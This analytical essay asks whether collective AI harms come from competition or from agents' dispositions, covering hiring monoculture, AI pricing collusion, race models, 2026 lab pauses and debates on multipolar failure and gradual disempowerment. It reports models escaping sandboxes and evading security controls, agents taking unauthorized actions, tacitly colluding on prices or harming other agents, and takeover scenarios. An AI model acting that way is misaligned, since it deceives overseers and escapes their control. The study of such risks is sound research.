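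The 60 per cent figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't give the chance that one model errs when another does, which is what matters in the hiring example. Some wrong answers are also tempting to almost anyone. If human experts agreed on 50 per cent of their shared mistakes, much of the models' agreement would come from the questions and not from their similar training. Even so, the finding makes it unsafe to assume that a second model provides an independent check.

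*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from Gradient Institute, distinguishes two ways in which groups of agents can fail together. In "monoculture collapse", agents built on similar models have the same weaknesses. In "conformity bias", agents reinforce one another's errors. Either could lead ten agents to agree on a false answer. The two can be told apart by preventing the agents from seeing one another's answers, since they will then agree less if the cause is conformity but will still agree if it is monoculture. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, because monoculture calls for using different models, while conformity calls for less communication between agents.

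### Why everyone might choose the same model

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* that ordinary competition can produce a monoculture that makes decisions worse. Employers may each do better by adopting a more accurate algorithm, yet make worse decisions overall once they have all adopted it, even if the algorithm never malfunctions.

The same effect appears in a small example with two firms and three applicants, only one of whom is good. The firms hire one person each, in random order. A firm's own staff rank the good applicant first 60 per cent of the time, and an algorithm does so 70 per cent of the time. Otherwise she is equally likely to come second or third. The table gives each firm's chance of hiring her.

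| Method | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Both rely on their staff | 44% | 44% |
| A uses the algorithm, B relies on its staff | 50.5% | 40.5% |
| Both use the algorithm | 42.5% | 42.5% |

Firms A and B each gain by using the algorithm, whatever the other does. But when both use it, they do worse than if neither had. If the algorithm causes the firm that hires first to overlook the good applicant, a second firm using the same ranking will hire her half the time, compared with 70 per cent of the time for a second firm using its own staff.

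We can explain why these firms adopt the same algorithm knowing only that they want good employees, as with the firms in the layoff model. Structure may thus explain why the algorithm's dispositions are so widespread, but the harm also depends on what those dispositions are, because an algorithm that never made mistakes would do no damage however many firms used it.

### What a simulation cannot settle

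Every simulation contains agents that follow some rule, so simulations might seem to favour the individualist from the start. In *On the Connection Between Agent-Based Simulation and Methodological Individualism*, Di Iorio and Chen argue that such simulations are individualist explanations, as long as individualism allows for structures that limit what people can do. They are replying to Marchionni and Ylikoski, who think the label "individualist" is confusing because these simulations also rely on assumptions about structure. All four agree that simulations need assumptions about both agents and structure.

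Researchers can learn more by varying the assumptions one at a time to see which ones affect the result. Di Iorio and Chen hold that constraints never affect people mechanically, because one has to understand how people interpret them. Zero-intelligence traders challenge this view. These programs pick random numbers below their budget limits and interpret nothing, yet the limits are enough to make the market efficient. The claim may still be true of most human conduct.

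Simulations are much weaker evidence of how often real markets behave this way. In the main pricing experiments, the researchers chose the formula for demand, kept the number of sellers fixed and let firms compete only on price. In a real market, a high price may attract a new competitor, and a manager may overrule the software after a customer complains. Language models' training data may also include textbooks that explain why price wars are bad for business, so the theory of collusion can influence the results of an experiment that is supposed to show how collusion arises. The range of replacements is limited too, because 42 runs of one model sample only that model's behaviour and do not show how 42 different companies would behave.

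Field data avoid some of these problems. Assad and colleagues studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose when both had apparently adopted the software, but not when only one had. This fits the laboratory results, since it takes two sellers to keep prices high. But the researchers had to infer from changes in pricing patterns which stations used the software. Adams and colleagues, cited by Fish and colleagues, found that markups grew faster at American firms that adopted AI pricing, but those firms may have been the ones best placed to raise prices anyway.

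A better test would use software updates. When a vendor changes the model behind its pricing tool, many sellers' agents acquire new dispositions at once, while the sellers' costs, customers and competitors stay the same. Researchers could compare markets where all the sellers use the tool with similar markets where none do. If prices moved soon after the update in the first group only, the model's dispositions would be part of the explanation. If prices stayed high through several very different models, the structural explanation would gain support. Researchers could also study the entry of a new competitor, which changes the market while the software stays the same. Both tests require knowing which firms use which tool, and firms rarely disclose this. One prominent law firm has advised companies not to disclose any information about their pricing algorithms.

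To study hiring, researchers could send the same fictitious applications to many employers and count how many qualified applicants all of them reject. They should compare that count with the number expected if employers made errors independently, and check whether employers with the same vendor agree more often than employers with different ones. Because employers may also agree when an applicant is weak, the applications should come in pairs that differ only in something irrelevant to the job, such as the layout of the CV. If one layout led to rejection by every employer that used a certain model and by few others, the shared model would be the likely cause.

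## Whether developers in a race could act otherwise

Competition is a common explanation for why AI developers take risks. In the structural version of this explanation, a developer will cut back on safety whatever its leaders value, because it would otherwise fall behind. If this is right, we can explain unsafe AI without knowing who runs the companies. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes a weaker claim, that teams which understand the dangers might still be tempted to divert resources from safety to beat a rival. Since teams can resist this temptation, we need to know how strong it is.

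### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a random capability, c, between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. This AI is a success with probability s, and otherwise there is a disaster.

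A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the teams' enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. If µ is large, teams differ a lot in capability, so skipping precautions rarely changes who wins.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. If all n teams choose the same safety level s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more than losing, so it gains εse/µ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it is now more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en). At that level, no team can do better by changing its own safety. If the formula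 gives more than 1, every team takes full precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results of their formulas for a race in which µ is 2.

| Teams and enmity | Risk of disaster if teams know nothing | If each knows its own capability | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
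| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity both make the race more dangerous. Concentration among developers, whatever its other harms, would therefore reduce this risk. However, adding teams can lower the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five.

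More surprisingly, information about capability can lead teams to take fewer precautions. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team only has to stay ahead of the second strongest. If its lead is 0.2 and enmity is 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and if the two teams are equally capable, it takes no precautions. Teams that know nothing about anyone's capability can't adjust their safety to a close contest.

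All the teams could do better. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for each team's expected payoff. For five teams that know nothing and have an enmity of 1, the payoff is 0.08, but it would be 0.2 if they all took full precautions.

The model doesn't prove the structural claim, because enmity is partly a disposition. In the race between five teams with no information, halving their enmity reduces the risk from 60 to 20 per cent, even with the same technology and number of teams. But enmity can also come from the structure. If the winner takes the whole market, anyone would hate to lose, and an agreement to share the profits would reduce enmity without making the teams like each other more.

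Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, so their results don't show what one unusually careful team could achieve. Suppose µ is 2 and there are two teams, one taking full precautions and the other taking none. The careless team wins seven times in eight, so the risk of disaster is 87.5 per cent, compared with 100 per cent if both were careless. As in the example of the ten developers, replacing one team reduces the risk only a little, though replacing both would prevent the disaster. If µ were 10, the careless team would win only about 60 per cent of the time, so one careful team would reduce the risk much more.

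*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that people willing to abandon safety may win the race. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects to build artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Like the earlier example of the hasty developers, this is an argument from selection, so it depends on developers having different dispositions.

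### Two labs, two games

In a simpler version of the race, two labs each choose caution or speed. The table shows what one lab gets in two games that differ only in how much joint caution is worth.

| Choice | Rival is cautious | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Caution, in the prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 |
| Caution, in the trust game | 5 | 1 |
| Speed, in either game | 4 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab that chooses speed gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival is cautious, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival is fast. Both labs therefore choose speed and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been cautious. Any lab that wants a higher payoff will do the same, so this is one of Latsis's single-exit situations.

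The trust game has two equilibria, one where both labs are cautious and one where both are fast. If the rival is cautious, a lab gets 5 from caution and only 4 from speed, but if the rival is fast, speed is better. A lab should therefore be cautious if it thinks the chance that its rival will be cautious is above 50 per cent. If that chance is 60 per cent, caution is worth 3.4 on average and speed 3.2. If it is 40 per cent, caution is worth 2.6 and speed 2.8. Labs with the same payoffs could behave in opposite ways, depending on what they expected of each other.

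It is often hard to tell which game real developers are playing, because their payoffs depend on both the structure of the race and their own values. *To regulate or not* (2019) presents a race model in which the risk falls only on the developer that ignores safety, and a strict liability law might have a similar effect. Such a law could make joint caution more attractive than rushing ahead of a careful rival. But a leader who cared about people outside her company might also value joint caution more highly, at 5 rather than the 3 a more commercial leader would give it.

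Even in a prisoner's dilemma, labs can have reason to be cautious if they play repeatedly, because the threat of retaliation can deter them from speeding up, as it deterred pricing programs from cutting prices. If going fast once would make its rival go fast in every later round, a lab does better by staying cautious as long as it values the next round at least half as much as the current one. This works only if each lab can see what the other is doing and no single round can decide the race for good.

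*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to develop AI and face a common risk of disaster. They can go on racing forever if the risk is low, but won't if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to sustain a slower pace. Armstrong and colleagues' finding about information looks like the opposite because their teams choose a level of safety only once, so knowing a rival's strength only shows a team how far to cut safety. In a longer race, the same knowledge lets a firm check whether its rival has slowed down too.

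OpenAI faced this trade-off in November 2026, when it published a measure of how well its models predict text. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who acknowledged that publishing the measure gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position but thought the need for shared safety measures was more important.

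In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race. They took account of what their opponent had done before, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain their choices. The effect of falling behind supports the structural claim, but people would also respond to an opponent's past conduct in the trust game. The experiment was a simple game, however, and its results may not apply to a chief executive, who has to answer to employees, regulators and investors.

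### Pledges and pauses in 2026

Anthropic used to imply that it would stop developing a model if it couldn't keep the risks acceptable. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped this commitment because of what the company called a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

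We would expect this in the prisoner's dilemma, but other parts of the policy fit the trust game better. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it was responding to what it expected rivals to do. It also made some stricter commitments for cases where it could be confident that other relevant developers were doing the same, whereas a lab in the prisoner's dilemma would choose speed even then.

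The old pledge was also weaker than it sounded. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that it had an escape clause in a footnote, which at first covered only an "extreme emergency". The second version of the policy let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely, and Anthropic kept its existing protections. They also say the pledge gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

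Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In the trust game, companies could weaken their commitments even if nobody's payoffs changed. If a rival's estimate of the chance that Anthropic would be cautious fell from 60 to 40 per cent, speed would become the rival's better choice.

Yet within months two leading developers slowed down without being legally required to. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox. Anthropic then disclosed a pause of its own. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product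 teams had stopped developing new features. The reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before they could go back. Axios also noted that neither company was stopping altogether and that the leading developers preferred the term "pacing".

OpenAI paused again in September. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that it stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety criteria. But by 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use.

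In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that this was unnecessary, although ETV Bharat reported that he also said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. Later that month, the leading American developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to establish safety standards.

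Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further on 30 November, announcing that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He says, in a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), that no incident prompted the delay and that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would be almost half its lead. The delay probably sets Anthropic back by less than that, because smaller-scale research has continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

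A few hours later OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which asks developers to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* compares the two plans. Amodei wants a law that would let public agencies or licensed inspectors block a model, whereas OpenAI relies on an agreement among developers and doesn't specify who would check that they keep to it. OpenAI also complains that a lab which slows down alone can't know whether others are doing the same. A lab would need that information in the trust game, but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where speed would be its best choice whatever the others did.

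### How much room did they have?

The pauses are hard to reconcile with the claim that competition makes every developer cut safety regardless of its values. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up time while their rivals could continue. Anthropic's latest delay is the best evidence that a company's dispositions matter, if Amodei is right that no incident prompted it. The leaders also disagreed publicly about how much restraint the industry needed.

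But OpenAI and Anthropic, which have different leaders and a history of disagreement, reacted to similar incidents in much the same way within a few weeks of each other. This suggests that their circumstances mattered more than their leaders' characters, even though those circumstances led them towards caution this time. A structural explanation of what they did may be right even if the familiar one, that competition always favours speed, is wrong.

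The restraint was also limited, since the pauses were partial and both companies continued to release products. In September Anthropic, followed by OpenAI, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. thezvi reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but haven't given them all the promised access, partly to protect trade secrets. Any company with valuable secrets would have the same reason to limit access.

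Incidents change developers' incentives, which makes the record hard to interpret. After a model has escaped once, a second escape would damage the company's reputation more, and its lawyers would find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. The same managers might then face the trust game instead of the prisoner's dilemma, even if they are no more scrupulous than before. OpenAI's pauses are therefore weak evidence of what its leaders would have done without the incidents.

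A developer's options also depend on how far ahead or behind it is. It can lose six weeks and stay in front if it is three months ahead, but not if it is only one month ahead. A company trying to catch up may oppose a general slowdown because it would stay behind for longer, so Zuckerberg's stance may reflect Meta's place in the race as much as his own views. Amodei says Anthropic's strategy of leading by example works better for a company in the lead.

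Competition for staff may also reward some kinds of safety work. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. If he is right, even a developer that cared only about profit would do some safety work.

The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* raises similar doubts about the six-week delay. Anthropic had gone public eleven days before Amodei published his essay, and its shares rose by about 7 per cent on the day the essay appeared, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day. Nobody outside the company saw the original training schedule, so outsiders can't check the delay. However, Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed in October. The legal risk of making a false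 statement there is a good reason to believe that the company did postpone something, but it doesn't show why.

### Changing the rules or the leaders

The most useful evidence would come from changing either the incentives or the leaders while the other stayed the same. Amodei's proposed law would change the incentives by making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. If Congress passed it, Meta and Anthropic would presumably both comply, but their compliance would show only that an enforceable rule can override whatever dispositions they have. Precautions the law left to the companies, such as how long they tested models beyond the minimum, would be more informative. If these precautions became similar under the same leaders, the earlier differences probably came from incentives. Large differences that persisted between companies in similar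 positions would be evidence of different dispositions.

A change of chief executive would be the opposite test, if the company's rivals, legal position and technical lead stayed roughly the same. Boards often replace a leader because the company is in trouble, so a retirement or an illness would be more informative than a dismissal. If the company became much quicker to release models under the new chief executive, the old one's disposition probably mattered. If nothing changed, either competition or the company's own procedures could be the reason. To tell which, we would need to compare the company with competitors that had different procedures.

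Anthropic will soon provide a smaller test. According to UA.News, Amodei has said the delay will continue if he isn't satisfied with the company's security by January. If a rival releases a much better model before then, Anthropic will have a strong reason to declare itself satisfied. Outsiders could learn something from its decision if the company published its security criteria beforehand and let an independent evaluator report whether it had met them. One decision would still prove little, so researchers could also record how long each developer tested every major model, how far ahead or behind it was at the time, and whether a rival had just announced a release. They could then see whether some companies consistently tested for longer than others in the same position. This would probably take years because there are so few leading developers.

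## Whether well-aligned AI systems would prevent the harm

An AI system is aligned with its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, if it does what that principal wants. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano used a slightly weaker definition, which requires only that the system try to do what we want. A system can be aligned in his sense and still fail through incompetence.

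Alignment is a disposition. If system-wide harms continued even when all AI systems were aligned, we could not blame those harms on badly disposed AI. But if alignment made the harms disappear, an explanation that mentioned only competition would have left out an essential factor, the dispositions of the AI systems.

### A walk to a restaurant

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Andrew Critch, 2021) argues that some processes tend to reach the same result whichever agents carry out each step. Critch calls these "robust agent-agnostic processes" and gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and she catches up. Different people lead at different times, but the group still arrives. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member to leave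 it. Critch thinks that, similarly, aligning or shutting down one AI system or company might be harder than changing the structure they all operate in, and might not prevent the harm.

His main example for AI is a story called the Production Web. Competing technology companies sell software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. Soon the software does most of the managers' work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another and eventually need no human workers. For a while people enjoy plentiful, cheap goods. By the time they realise that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the factories are too well defended and too important to daily life for anyone to stop them. The companies use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, and humanity dies out.

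Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, some banks automate themselves to keep up with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies, and stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Every version ends the same way, which Critch explains by a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures from a course, as a thermostat does. In these stories the mechanism is competition, because any company or country that accepts slower production to keep people involved loses ground to those that don't.

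The stories illustrate the idea but can't show that it is true, since Critch chose the endings. The order of automation and the organisations that carry it out differ between the stories, but in every version the companies aim roughly to maximise production. A full replacement test would also change the goals of the companies' AI systems. A later reviewer of the post questioned Critch's assumption that firms nearly always make the most efficient change. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can object.

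Critch thinks the harm can be explained by agents as well as by competitive pressure. We could say that many agents together destroyed humanity, or that competitive pressure gradually excluded people from control. He considers these accounts complementary, like chemical and biological descriptions of the human body. The first suggests giving every agent a strong preference against marginalising people, and the second suggests reducing the pressure.

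Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, emphasizes structure more. Commenting as tkgilbert, he wrote that a process is agent-agnostic when roles, such as producer and consumer, explain the major decisions better than particular agents do. To explain such a failure, he would first ask whether the market has monopolies, unions and independent regulators, and then what any one firm might do.

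### What an aligned company would do with its money

Christiano objected in the comments under Critch's post that an aligned company would automate as fully as the others, trade in the same network and produce about as efficiently. It would use its profits as its owners wished, and if they were running short of food or water, it would work hard to secure more. He asked at what point such a company would start to act against its owners, and why an aligned AI chief executive would not simply explain the danger to the board. Another researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, also thought the AI systems in the stories were misaligned in the ordinary sense.

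One possible answer is that companies that spend money on people lose out to companies that reinvest everything. Christiano thought this would happen far too slowly to matter. Suppose people save 99 per cent of their income on average and you save 95 per cent. He estimated that your share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the saving rate, your share would fall by just under a third. Either way, you would be thousands of times richer than when you started.

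Critch replied with a story about a company whose AI chief executive at first consults the board regularly. The consultations slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to hold fewer of them. The AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to proceed. Other companies' boards do the same. Each wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, and Critch mentions antitrust law as one obstacle.

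Oversight could slow growth much more than saving a little less would. If companies that consult their boards grow half as fast as those that don't, they will have grown 100-fold when the others have grown 10,000-fold, and their size relative to the others will have fallen by 99 per cent. Neither Christiano nor Critch gave measurements of this slowdown, although their disagreement depends heavily on its size.

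They also disagreed about whether this chief executive was aligned. Critch called it highly but not perfectly aligned, and warned that small shortfalls can add up. If each decision independently has a 99.99 per cent chance of being acceptable, the chance that 10,000 decisions are all acceptable is about 37 per cent. For a million decisions it is practically zero. A company can reverse most bad decisions, but errors do lasting harm if they are irreversible or tend in the same direction. Competition might push them in the same direction if it rewards errors that save time. Christiano replied that a system is a central example of misalignment if it keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants.

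Part of this dispute is about what "aligned" means. On Christiano's usage, alignment would prevent the harm, but an aligned system would have to recognise when its board was giving instructions that the board would later regret. If a system only has to obey those instructions to count as aligned, aligned systems could take part in the whole process.

In another reply, Critch describes a case in which people have the harmful dispositions. He imagines two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A group emerges in one of them that cares only about efficiency, and its AI serves it faithfully. The group makes its culture more productive, so the other culture lets a similar group grow to keep up. Christiano asked why such people would outcompete others who care about human flourishing but also invest for the future. Critch said that rivals would often find it easiest to copy the efficient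 group or invest in it. His answer explains how the group's habits would spread once it was ahead, but it doesn't explain why the group would get ahead in the first place.

An AI system can also do what a company asks without doing what the company's owners want. One commenter gave the example of a shareholder whose company raises its share price by poisoning her. The AI may be perfectly aligned if its principal is the company, but not if its principal is the shareholder.

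Christiano published a similar story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), and Rohin Shah discussed the two together. Shah thought each story required both a coordination failure and an alignment failure, and that the stories would no longer be very plausible if people fixed either one. Critch agreed. If Shah is right, competition and the AI systems' dispositions would each explain only part of such a catastrophe, just as malice and cheap language models each explained only part of the fake reviews.

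### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a process in which no AI system has to seize power. People control institutions deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, but institutions also serve people because they depend on them. Businesses need workers, who then spend their wages on things they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police who will obey him. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence is easy to overlook because we have never lived without it. AI could end this dependence by doing the work that institutions now need people to do.

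Suppose a policy would cut workers' taxable income by a fifth. A government that raises 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on work would lose 16 per cent of its revenue. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and workers only 5 per cent, the government would lose 1 per cent. It would then have a much weaker financial reason to avoid the policy, even if no official wanted to hurt workers.

Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which can become less dependent on their citizens. The comparison is suggestive, but such states differ in other ways too. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil in 1969, perhaps because its institutions were already strong or because it kept taxing ordinary workers. The argument also extends to culture. An ideology that ruined its followers used to lose the people who spread it, but AI systems could keep spreading it without human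 followers.

One institution might not be able to make up for another's failure. If AI replaced most workers, a government could support them with taxes on AI profits. But the workers would then depend for their income on a government that no longer relied on their taxes. Companies that profited from automation could also use those profits to influence laws and public opinion.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, the harm could occur even if each AI system successfully followed its own local goals, with one serving a company well and another a ministry, for example. They conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent it.

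Some dispositions would matter more once people were no longer needed, so this explanation is not purely structural. An official who needs workers' taxes has a reason to look after the workers, whatever her character. If she no longer needs the taxes, her character may be the workers' main protection. Kulveit and colleagues answer that decision-makers who resist replacing people will eventually lose out to those who don't. This selection argument requires strong competition between companies or states, and evidence that those who keep people involved would fall behind as a result.

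### Advisers who tell the truth

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, argued in the comments on the Production Web that aligned AI would help people stop such a process. AI advisers aligned well enough not to lie about an approaching catastrophe would warn government leaders that they and everyone else were going to die. Shulman thought a handful of governments could then force a slowdown, since the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than 40 trillion dollars of the world's output of about 130 trillion, and China more than 14 trillion. So few governments could bargain with each other, and they were rich enough to bear the cost. They would also be more strongly motivated to survive than they are to protect the climate.

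Shulman admitted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. Critch was less confident, and put the chance that a race between cultures would lead to human extinction this century at 10 per cent or more.

Another commenter described a war that neither side wants. Two governments hand over military decisions to AI systems that try to serve them but are worse at strategy than the governments believe. The systems commit themselves to instant retaliation and persuade their leaders that this is safe. A false alarm then starts a war that moves too fast for anyone to stop. Shulman doubted that leaders would delegate so completely to systems so bad at forecasting. The systems are aligned in Christiano's sense, because they are trying to do what their governments want. The story therefore shows only that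 aligned systems can still cause harm if they are incompetent.

Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They think the companies that benefited would use their growing wealth to prevent this, and that governments could use AI to predict and suppress protest. These are good reasons to expect coordination to be difficult, but they don't show that honest AI advisers would be useless, since an adviser could tell citizens who was paying for lobbying.

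Gradual disempowerment may be harder to warn about than imminent extinction because it has no date on which leaders can expect to die. Kulveit and colleagues sketch one simplified path in which wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. An adviser might have to persuade people to give something up while their pay was rising, since that is when action would be easiest. A leader whose own power was growing might also believe the warning and ignore it.

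Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios more generally for including only feedback that makes things worse. He expects people to interpret what is happening, to organise and to fight over it, possibly before AI has done much of what they fear. Expectations about AI could change how it develops, just as customers who expect a sound bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. He proposes the term "social singularity" for a sudden social break that people bring about because they expect very advanced AI.

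Jedlička is right that a forecast that leaves out opposition is incomplete, and the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 suggest that alarm can slow development. But protest often works because employers and governments need the protesters, and a strike puts little pressure on an employer if AI can do the strikers' jobs. Opposition would therefore have the most power early on, when the loss of influence would be hardest to see and honest advisers could help most.

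### Safe agents in an unsafe group

*Institutional AI* makes a stronger claim than Kulveit and colleagues. It argues that even if safety training produced perfectly aligned agents, the way they were organised could still cause failures. It proposes that three features of a group predict such failures: the pattern of communication among its agents, how much of their reasoning stays hidden, and how far their goals drift apart. For example, dense connections let agents coordinate quickly but also let errors spread quickly.

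The paper argues for this claim but does not demonstrate it. It relies largely on an earlier classification of risks by some of the same authors, which is also the source of the three features. Some of the evidence concerns agents that harmed other agents or destroyed resources to obtain materials faster. Unless their users wanted this, these agents were not perfectly aligned. The paper also says that its thesis about groups follows from an earlier thesis, that models can acquire goals that their training does not fully determine. To that extent, the failures result from imperfect alignment and are weak evidence about groups whose members do what their principals want.

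The paper's game theory applies even to perfectly aligned agents, because such agents can still leave their principals in a prisoner's dilemma. The proposed remedy is a system of rules with penalties larger than anything an agent could gain by breaking them. In the earlier two-lab example, the payoff for speed was always 1 higher than for caution, so a penalty of more than 1 for speed would make caution the better choice. Someone would still have to detect violations and enforce the penalty. A companion paper applies the framework to AI agents that might collude in a simulated market, but that kind of experiment mainly tests the remedy.

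The pricing experiments by Fish and colleagues come closer to testing the claim itself. Their agents served the sellers so well that customers paid more. Evidently, an agent aligned with its principal doesn't necessarily protect anyone else. But the sellers gained, so these experiments don't show that aligned agents would let their own principals come to harm.

### Ten firms with loyal advisers

In one version of the layoff model, the principals do come to harm. Suppose each of ten firms can automate one more task, and the task is difficult enough that automating it saves the firm only 20. As in the original example, each automated task costs the sector 35 in sales, or 3.5 per firm. An aligned adviser would have to tell its firm that automating is worth 16.5, whatever the others do. But if all ten firms automate, each saves 20 and loses 35, which leaves it 15 worse off than if none had.

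An adviser that wants the best for its firm should therefore look for an agreement. Kosoy suggested that aligned AI systems could design AI that was better at cooperating, so solving alignment might also solve much of the coordination problem. In the example, whether the advisers can reach an agreement depends on what kind of promises they can make.

If the firms can leave an agreement at any time, only an agreement among six of them will last. The other four still automate and gain 6 each, while each member loses 14, slightly less than the 15 it would lose if all ten automated. If one member left, the remaining five would lose 17.5 each by keeping the agreement and would do better to abandon it, so no member has a reason to leave. In a group of seven or more, a firm that leaves and automates ends up 16.5 better off, because the remaining members still do better by keeping the agreement than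 by abandoning it.

Now suppose the advisers can bind their firms in advance to a different agreement, which takes effect only if all ten sign and which no firm can leave afterwards. If any firm refuses, they all automate and lose 15 each. If they all sign, nobody loses anything, so every firm signs. The advisers are equally loyal, honest and well informed in both cases, but now they can make commitments that others can rely on. If antitrust law forbade the agreement, even the best advisers could not use it.

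Much of the disagreement between Christiano and Critch is about whether an AI agent aligned with its user's wishes would also be willing and able to solve problems between users. An aligned agent is willing if its user would gain from an agreement. It may not be willing if the losses fall on outsiders, such as customers or laid-off workers, and its user doesn't care about them. Even a willing agent may be unable to solve the problem, just as a loyal lawyer can fail to reach a settlement. Critch thinks that cooperation between AI systems needs its own research. Shulman expects that aligned systems could do much of that research once they were capable enough, and he considers coordination between people during the development of AI more important.

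Researchers could test part of this by giving each AI agent a different user, checking in advance that it follows that user's wishes, and then placing the agents in a situation like that of the ten firms. The experiment should vary the quality of alignment and the strength of competition separately. If Shah is right, either better alignment or weaker competition should greatly reduce the harm. In some runs the agents should be able to talk but not to bind their users, and in others they should be able to do both. If well-aligned agents found a lasting solution just by talking, that would support Christiano's side. If they succeeded only when they could make binding agreements, the rules would be the missing part of the explanation. Some of the people affected should have no agent, to show whether the agents reach agreements at those people's expense.

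Laboratory experiments can't show whether real boards would give up oversight. Researchers could instead record how often companies review their AI systems' decisions, whether companies that review fewer decisions grow faster, and whether competitors then copy them. These records would also provide the missing estimate of what oversight costs.

To track gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues propose measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. A high share would not by itself prove that people had lost influence, because the systems might be doing what people wanted. Researchers would learn more by comparing places that had automated at different speeds and checking whether governments and employers there still changed course when people objected.

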